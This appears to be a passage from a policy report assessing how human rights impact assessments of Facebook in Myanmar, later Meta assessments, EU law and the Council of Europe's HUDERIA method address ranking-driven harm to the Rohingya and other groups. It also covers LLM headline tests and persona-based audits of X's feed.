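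The proposed timing is also a problem. Latonero and Agarwal wrote about a company "contemplating entry into the market", but Facebook had no office in Myanmar and its app came preinstalled on people's phones, so the company may never have explicitly decided to enter. Rapid growth in users, or a government opening up its telecoms market, would be a better trigger for an assessment.

The hot spot label also has to be applied selectively. Facebook had users in nearly 200 countries, and if every election counted as a hot spot, most of them would qualify within a few years. BSR faced the same problem when considering where Facebook should build local teams, and suggested choosing countries by the severity of the risks, Facebook's market share and its leverage. Myanmar would have ranked high on at least the first two.

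### Unequal errors and amplification

Latonero and Agarwal wanted assessors to test AI systems for discrimination, including discrimination against groups defined by a combination of characteristics. Their main example was a 2018 study of IBM, Microsoft and Face++ software that classifies people's gender from photographs. The software did worse on women than on men, worse on darker skin than on lighter skin, and worst on women with darker skin. An assessor who checked only sex or only skin colour would have underestimated the problem.

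Testing for unequal errors is sound, but it would not have caught what Latonero and Agarwal accused News Feed of doing. Face classification software harms the people it misclassifies. A ranking system could predict the tastes of Rohingya and Buddhist users equally well, and so pass the test, while filling the Buddhist users' feeds with lies about the Rohingya. This harms the people the posts are about, including those who have never used Facebook. Latonero and Agarwal said assessors should ask how a system might be "weaponized" against a persecuted minority, but they offered no method for finding out. One option would be to compare the reach of posts attacking the Rohingya with that of other posts from similar accounts.

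Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, came closer to measuring harm to the people a model writes about. They turned three of the factors that BSR had used (scale, scope and likelihood) into tests for language models. They asked five models to write headlines for news articles about Donald Trump's false claim in 2024 that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. They checked whether each headline made clear that the claim was false and, if it did not, whether it named Haitians or migrants.

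Overall, 18.5% of the headlines left the claim uncorrected. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did best, at 13.8%, and LLaMA 4 Maverick worst, at 24.8%. But Claude named the ethnic group in 72.8% of the headlines where it failed, the highest rate of the five models, which a single score would have hidden. Raman and her colleagues judged remediability after the tests rather than in them, because it depends on the organisation using the model.

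Small gaps between models mean little, because the automatic labels agreed with human ones only about 79% of the time. The study also covered one story in English, and Raman and colleagues said the measures would not transfer easily to other fields. For a platform like Facebook, an assessor would also have to count readers, since a bad headline that reaches ten million people is a much bigger problem than one that reaches ten.

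### Who pays the assessor?

An assessor paid by a company can still find that the company contributed to harm, as BSR did in the case of posts Facebook wrongly removed. But Facebook could easily remedy that harm by restoring the posts. A finding that its ranking had contributed to incitement against the Rohingya could have supported claims from hundreds of thousands of refugees. There is no sign that Facebook pressed BSR to avoid that conclusion, but it did comment on the draft, and the published version does not show what changed as a result.

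The limits on what BSR examined may have mattered more than how the assessment was funded. A better contract would require the assessor to test whether ranking contributed to the harm, specify the data the company must hand over, and commit the company to publishing its comments on the draft. BSR had advised Facebook to consider paying local groups through a third party to protect their independence, and the same arrangement could work for assessors. Latonero and Agarwal left open how to fund assessments outside companies.

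More technical methods won't remove the danger of ethics washing. Raman and colleagues warned that organisations might adopt their framework for public relations or "regulatory box-checking" without changing anything important.

### What can outsiders measure?

Latonero and Agarwal suggested that civil society groups consider doing their own assessment if a company refuses to do one. They did not know whether this could work like an external audit of an algorithm. Outsiders now have much better tools than they did in 2021.

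Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024, during and after the US election. A language model operated each account according to one of 14 fixed personas, based on census and survey data, and chose which posts to like and whom to follow. Every account used both X's algorithmic feed and the chronological feed of followed accounts. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed. In the algorithmic feed, the share of toxic posts was 39% higher and the share of polarizing posts was 32% higher.

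The averages hid a large difference by political leaning. The algorithmic feed had 80% more toxic content for left-leaning personas, but the researchers found no significant change for right-leaning ones. A national average in Myanmar could likewise have hidden a surge among soldiers or among Buddhists in Rakhine. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of ranking, because X's algorithmic feed also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow.

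Outsiders can also test alternative ranking algorithms without needing the platforms' agreement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a Chrome extension that intercepted people's Facebook, X and Reddit feeds and re-ranked the posts before they appeared on screen. It randomly assigned users to one of five new ranking algorithms or to a control group. About 17,000 people installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week.

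Neither method would have worked well in Myanmar in 2017. Most people there went online by phone, and few used a desktop browser. Artificial accounts would also have worked poorly, because News Feed drew heavily on posts from friends, and a new account has none. Secret groups and Messenger would have remained hidden. Any results might also have soon been out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues, 2025) tried to repeat earlier outside audits and found that their results were hard to reproduce and held only for a short time, because the platform kept changing.

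Outsiders can show that a ranked feed contains more hateful material than an unranked one, which is useful evidence of contribution. But they cannot count how many people saw a particular post or reconstruct what a feed looked like years ago. The company can easily count viewers, and it can reconstruct old feeds if it has kept the data. Facebook also had experience with suitable experiments. It once altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users to study how emotions spread, according to *Outer Limits* (2026), a paper on experiments within Reddit's interface. The paper also notes that such research has generally depended on the platforms' cooperation, and that platforms have increasingly restricted researchers' access to data.

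This is the best argument for the last proposal, a "smart mix" (the Guiding Principles' phrase) of voluntary and mandatory measures. Latonero and Agarwal wanted governments to consider requiring human rights due diligence, with rules on when companies must carry out assessments, and to apply the same discipline to the AI that public agencies build or buy. They also thought the rules should be fairly specific, citing Ruggie's warning about "self-defined standards and storytelling by firms". For a platform, the rules would have to require data on who saw what and why, since the assessment Facebook published in 2018 could have satisfied a law that merely required one.

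## Which of these proposals have law and company practice taken up since 2021?

Facebook followed much of BSR's advice, though it was slow with some of it and later dropped other parts. *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), the company's response to BSR, reported that Facebook had hired 99 of the 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers it aimed to have by the end of that year. It had also stopped offering Zawgyi as an interface option to new users. Its systems now found 63% of the roughly 64,000 items of hate speech it acted on in Myanmar over three months.

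Warofka also announced changes to ranking. Facebook would show graphic violence and dehumanising comments to fewer people while reviewers checked them, and it planned to demote posts from people and pages in Myanmar that published spammy or sensational material. It was working with partners to study how harmful posts spread, as BSR had suggested. Facebook therefore adjusted its ranking after the assessment but, as Latonero and Agarwal complained, did not re-examine that ranking.

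BSR had also asked Facebook to preserve evidence. The company kept data from the military accounts it removed in 2018, and in August 2020 it began giving data to the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar. But that same year it opposed The Gambia's request for similar records in an American court.

Facebook took longest to adopt the stand-alone human rights policy. In 2018 Warofka wrote only that the company was "looking into" one, and it was not in place until March 2021. The policy commits the company to the UN Guiding Principles, and two senior executives oversee it. Hakim replied a week later in *Do Not Trust Facebook to Enforce Human Rights* that a policy statement would not change the economic incentives behind the company's failures. Meta has published a human rights report every year since 2022, which is the regular reporting BSR wanted. But it no longer publishes enforcement data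 for Myanmar, so nobody outside the company can update the 63% figure.

### Later country assessments

BSR had advised Facebook to assess other high-risk countries too. *An Update on Facebook's Human Rights Work in Asia and Around the World* (Sissons and Warofka, May 2020) presented three assessments that the company had commissioned in 2018. BSR carried out the one on Cambodia. Article One, a consulting firm, wrote the other two, *Assessing the Human Rights Impact of the Facebook Platform in Sri Lanka* (2018) and *Assessing the Human Rights Impact of Facebook's Platforms in Indonesia* (2018).

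Article One also wrote *Assessing the Human Rights Impact of Meta's Platforms in the Philippines* (2021). In 2022 Meta released a summary of the law firm Foley Hoag's assessment of Meta's human rights impact in India, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. That year the company also published BSR's review of how it had moderated posts during the May 2021 violence in Israel and Palestine.

| Country and assessor | Did it examine ranking? | How did it connect the company to harm? | What was published? |
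|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka, Article One | One sentence, saying algorithms built to drive engagement had potentially made harm worse | Facebook contributed to spreading rumours and hate speech, which may have led to violence | Summary |
| Indonesia, Article One | Almost the same sentence, and a note that Facebook had since addressed concerns about ranking | Slow responses and a lack of due diligence may have contributed to harm | Summary |
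| Cambodia, BSR | Not in the summary | No finding of contribution in the summary | Summary |
| Philippines, Article One | No, but it advised Meta to assess its business model | Slow responses may have made harm worse | Summary |
| India, Foley Hoag | Impossible to check without the full text | Meta's summary mentions potential "salient human rights risks" | Meta's own summary |
| Israel and Palestine, BSR | It looked at why posts lost visibility, not at what gained it | Meta's own actions appear to have harmed Palestinian users' rights | Summary |

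In the same year as the Myanmar assessment, Article One concluded that Facebook had contributed to spreading hatred in Sri Lanka. Facebook paid for both assessments. Article One used a different test from BSR's, asking whether Facebook had encouraged or facilitated the harm, whether it had done adequate due diligence, and whether it knew or should have known. Local groups said they had been trying to alert the company since 2009, and that it was largely unresponsive until the government blocked social media in March 2018. Such warnings count against the company under a test like this, which resembles John Ruggie's. The choice of test may therefore have affected the conclusions more than the source of funding did.

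Article One was much weaker on ranking. It described the engagement algorithms in Sri Lanka and Indonesia as "now phased out" and offered no evidence about what they had done. That was too generous, since Facebook's staff were still blaming engagement optimisation in 2019, according to internal documents that Amnesty International used. Article One also recommended letting users opt out of Facebook's curation altogether. In 2020, Facebook said it was reducing the reach of frequently reshared messages in Sri Lanka.

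The review of Israel and Palestine examined Meta's systems most closely. BSR saw internal data and individual moderation cases, and found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, relative to the number of speakers. Meta also had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. An outsourced worker had put #AlAqsa on a block list, which hid posts about one of Islam's holiest mosques from search results. Latonero and Agarwal wanted this sort of technical evidence, but most of it was about how Meta removed posts rather than how it promoted them.

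Meta accepted most of this advice. By its final update on the review, Meta had committed to carry out ten of the 21 recommendations in full and four in part, agreed to study the feasibility of six, and declined one (Meta, 2025). According to Meta (2022), the review was done as rapid due diligence instead of a full impact assessment so that it could start quickly.

Meta has become less open about its assessments since Myanmar. It published the Myanmar assessment in full, which the Global Network Initiative praised in *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018), but it did not publish any of the six later ones in full. There can be good reasons for this. In the Philippines, people had threatened Meta's representatives, and Meta worried about the safety of those who had taken part. But a company can remove names and still publish the analysis.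 In 2022, campaigners demanded the full texts on India and Palestine and the terms of Meta's contracts with its assessors, in a statement that Scoop published as *From Palestine To India, Meta Must Step Up And Protect The Rights Of The Global Majority*. The contracts would show whether anyone had asked the assessors to look at ranking.

All of these assessments also came after Facebook was well established in the country, and several followed violence. A policy brief from the Toda Peace Institute, written about a year and a half after BSR's report, had proposed better timing. Under its proposal, companies would commission an assessment as soon as their product became available in a country, whether or not they had an office there, and at the latest before it became mainstream.

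### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Meta loosened its moderation worldwide. In its human rights report for 2025, Meta (2026) explained that it now allows more discussion of subjects such as immigration and gender, and focuses its automated systems on illegal and high-severity content. For less severe violations, it waits for users to complain. It also requires a much higher level of confidence before its systems take a post down. In the US, it replaced professional fact-checkers with notes written by users.

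One of the changes was to how Meta ranked political content. Meta had been limiting how much of it people saw since 2021, but began recommending more, based on signals such as what each person had liked. Latonero and Agarwal thought this kind of change should prompt a new assessment.

Meta says that it assessed the risks beforehand and took account of safeguards such as user reports. It adds that it may keep searching proactively for hateful posts in countries in crisis, such as Libya. It has not published the assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covered Myanmar. Human Rights Myanmar said at the time of the announcement, in *Meta/Facebook changes threaten Myanmar’s digital space*, that there was no sign of adequate due diligence outside the US. Meta's report mentions no new country assessment and still takes its list of main risks from a company-wide exercise in 2022.

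Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) is the best evidence of what happened next in Myanmar. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the group collected 232 public Facebook posts that, in its judgment, international law would allow or require states to restrict. More than half targeted the Rohingya. After a month, 132 were no longer online. The group reported the other 100, and Facebook removed three, then another 13 on appeal, leaving 84 online. Facebook rejected many of the reports after exactly 96 or 120 hours, so the group suspected that some had reached a deadline without anyone reading them.

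User reports are a poor safeguard if they work this badly. The group had no comparable test from before the 2025 changes, so it couldn't show that those changes were responsible. Its sample also came from keyword searches, recommendations and tips, so it can't be used to estimate how common such posts are. Worldwide, Meta removed 2.5 million items for hateful conduct in the second half of 2025, down from 12.2 million a year earlier. Some of that drop must come from the looser rules, and some may come from fewer mistaken removals, which was Meta's stated aim.

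Human Rights Myanmar also planned to measure whether Facebook's algorithm amplified hatred. It gave up after months of monitoring, mainly because the platforms did not release enough data. Five years after the 2021 paper, outsiders therefore still could not answer its main question for Myanmar.

In May 2026, Meta also announced 8,000 job cuts, some of them in the integrity teams that deal with hate speech and manipulation, according to *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, a blog post from the digital rights network APC. The post cites reports from the following month of a plan to hand 90% of content moderation to AI. BSR had wanted more automated detection too, but alongside a larger team that knew Myanmar.

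Shareholders have tried to get more information from Meta. PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* records a proposal that asked the board to report on how well the company's due diligence prevents mass violations in conflict areas. The proposal cited Myanmar and particularly emphasized Gaza. In 2022 shareholders had already voted down a request for an independent human rights assessment of Meta's targeted advertising, which the board opposed. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so no such request can pass without his support.

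### What the law now requires

Latonero and Agarwal thought voluntary action would not be enough. The EU has since created three relevant duties. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, has published a voluntary method called HUDERIA.

| | Digital Services Act, Article 34 | AI Act, Article 27 | Corporate due diligence directive | HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
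| Who must assess? | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Public bodies and private providers of public services that use high-risk AI, and firms that use it for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign ones with more than €1.5 billion in EU turnover | Nobody, though governments and companies can choose to |
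| When? | Every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on the risks | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 | From July 2029, then at least every five years and after significant changes | Throughout the system's life |
| What must they examine? | Risks to fundamental rights, elections, public security and health, and from illegal content, including the role of recommender systems | Who the system will affect, how it could harm them, human oversight, and what happens if things go wrong | Harm to human rights and the environment from the company, its subsidiaries and its business partners | The system, its setting, and the scale, scope, reversibility and likelihood of harm |
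| What is published? | Assessments and audit reports, with confidential parts removed | For public bodies, usually a summary in an EU database | An annual statement | Nothing is required |
| Who enforces it? | Mainly the European Commission, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | National market surveillance authorities | National authorities, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Nobody |

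Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to what the 2021 paper proposed. It requires Facebook to examine its ranking and consider how the service might amplify illegal content. Independent auditors check the platform's compliance every year, and approved researchers can ask for internal data. In October 2025, however, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain even public data.

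But the law covers only systemic risks "in the Union". Facebook would have to consider how anti-Rohingya posts affect refugees living in Ireland, but not how the same posts affect people in Rakhine. Users in Myanmar might still benefit if Meta fixed a fault in its ranking system for Europe and applied the fix everywhere, though nothing obliges it to do so.

The AI Act would not have helped, because its list of high-risk uses does not include social media ranking. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommender systems of the largest platforms, but the final law left them out. Article 27 also places the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights only on certain organisations that use AI, such as a welfare office, and a private social network is not one of them. The EU has since postponed that duty by 16 months from 2 August 2026.

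The due diligence directive has the best chance of covering a case like Myanmar, because it applies to harm anywhere in the world and Meta's European revenue is far above the threshold. Whether it would apply depends on whether Facebook itself helped cause the harm, the question that divided BSR and its critics. The directive covers a company's own operations, but after a sale it covers only business partners that distribute, transport or store the product, not what customers do with it. It probably would not apply if users alone caused the harm, as BSR reasoned, but it arguably would if Facebook's ranking contributed, because the company does the ranking itself, though no court has decided this.

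The EU also weakened the directive before any company had to comply. The 2024 version covered companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, and gave victims a common EU basis for claiming damages. The 2026 revision removed that basis and left such claims to national law, a change that matters most to people in the Rohingya's position.

HUDERIA, which the Council of Europe adopted in November 2024 to support its treaty on AI, is very close to the method of the 2021 paper. An assessor studies the system and the society together, consults the people affected, plans how to reduce the harm, and repeats the work as things change. Companies can choose whether to use it, so Facebook would not have had to use it in Myanmar even if it had existed then. The treaty binds only states that ratify it and leaves them considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies. The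 United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

### A complaint that used the paper

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, an older set of recommendations from governments to companies, do extend to Myanmar. They include the responsibility to respect human rights. Each participating government runs a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints and offers mediation but cannot order a company to pay.

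According to OECD Watch, 16 Rohingya complained about Facebook to the Irish contact point on 9 December 2021, with help from Victim Advocates International. They chose Ireland because Facebook's subsidiary there ran the company's operations outside North America. They said Facebook had contributed to the abuses of 2017 and failed to provide a remedy. They wanted it to pay for schools in the refugee camp at Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh.

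The complaint relies on Latonero and Agarwal's paper, published nine months earlier. The complainants apply the paper's advice for future assessors to Facebook's past conduct, arguing that the company failed to do its due diligence because it had no baseline assessment. They say a baseline would have warned Facebook about the army's persecution of minorities and the laws it used to silence critics. They criticize BSR less than the paper does, citing BSR's assessment as an example of what a baseline could have contained and objecting mainly that it came too late.

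The argument is sound within its limits, since the persecution was public knowledge long before Facebook arrived, but it has not yet produced a remedy. The Irish office passed the case to its American counterpart in June 2022, and the OECD's case database entry, *An NGO & a social media company*, still listed it as "in progress" in late 2025.

### What AI developers have published

Companies began assessing the human rights impacts of AI products before the 2021 paper. Google published a summary of BSR's assessment of a tool that recognises celebrities' faces, and the Global Network Initiative's *Increasing Transparency on Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments* lists that summary as an example of openness. The tool was a narrow product with fairly predictable uses, whereas a general language model is much harder to assess because people can use it for almost anything in almost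 any country.

None of the leading developers seems to have published a full human rights impact assessment of such a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release long technical documents with their models, reporting tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and often for bias or harmful answers. These tests can reveal risks to people's rights, but they generally start from the model's capabilities and don't involve asking people in a particular country how it might affect them.

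Meta's human rights policy covers the whole company, but Meta does not describe a human rights assessment of Llama 4, which it released in 2025. It describes filtering the training data and adding safeguards after training. In its human rights report for 2024, Meta (2025) wrote that it had checked training data for signs that a model might produce harmful content, including whether a dataset represented different demographic groups. Its framework for its most advanced AI has three steps that resemble an impact assessment: anticipate the risks, evaluate and reduce them, then decide whether to release the model. The framework concentrates on catastrophes involving cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, so a model that helped people write convincing lies about a persecuted minority could pass its checks.

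The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious effects on fundamental rights. Like the Digital Services Act, it addresses risks in the EU.
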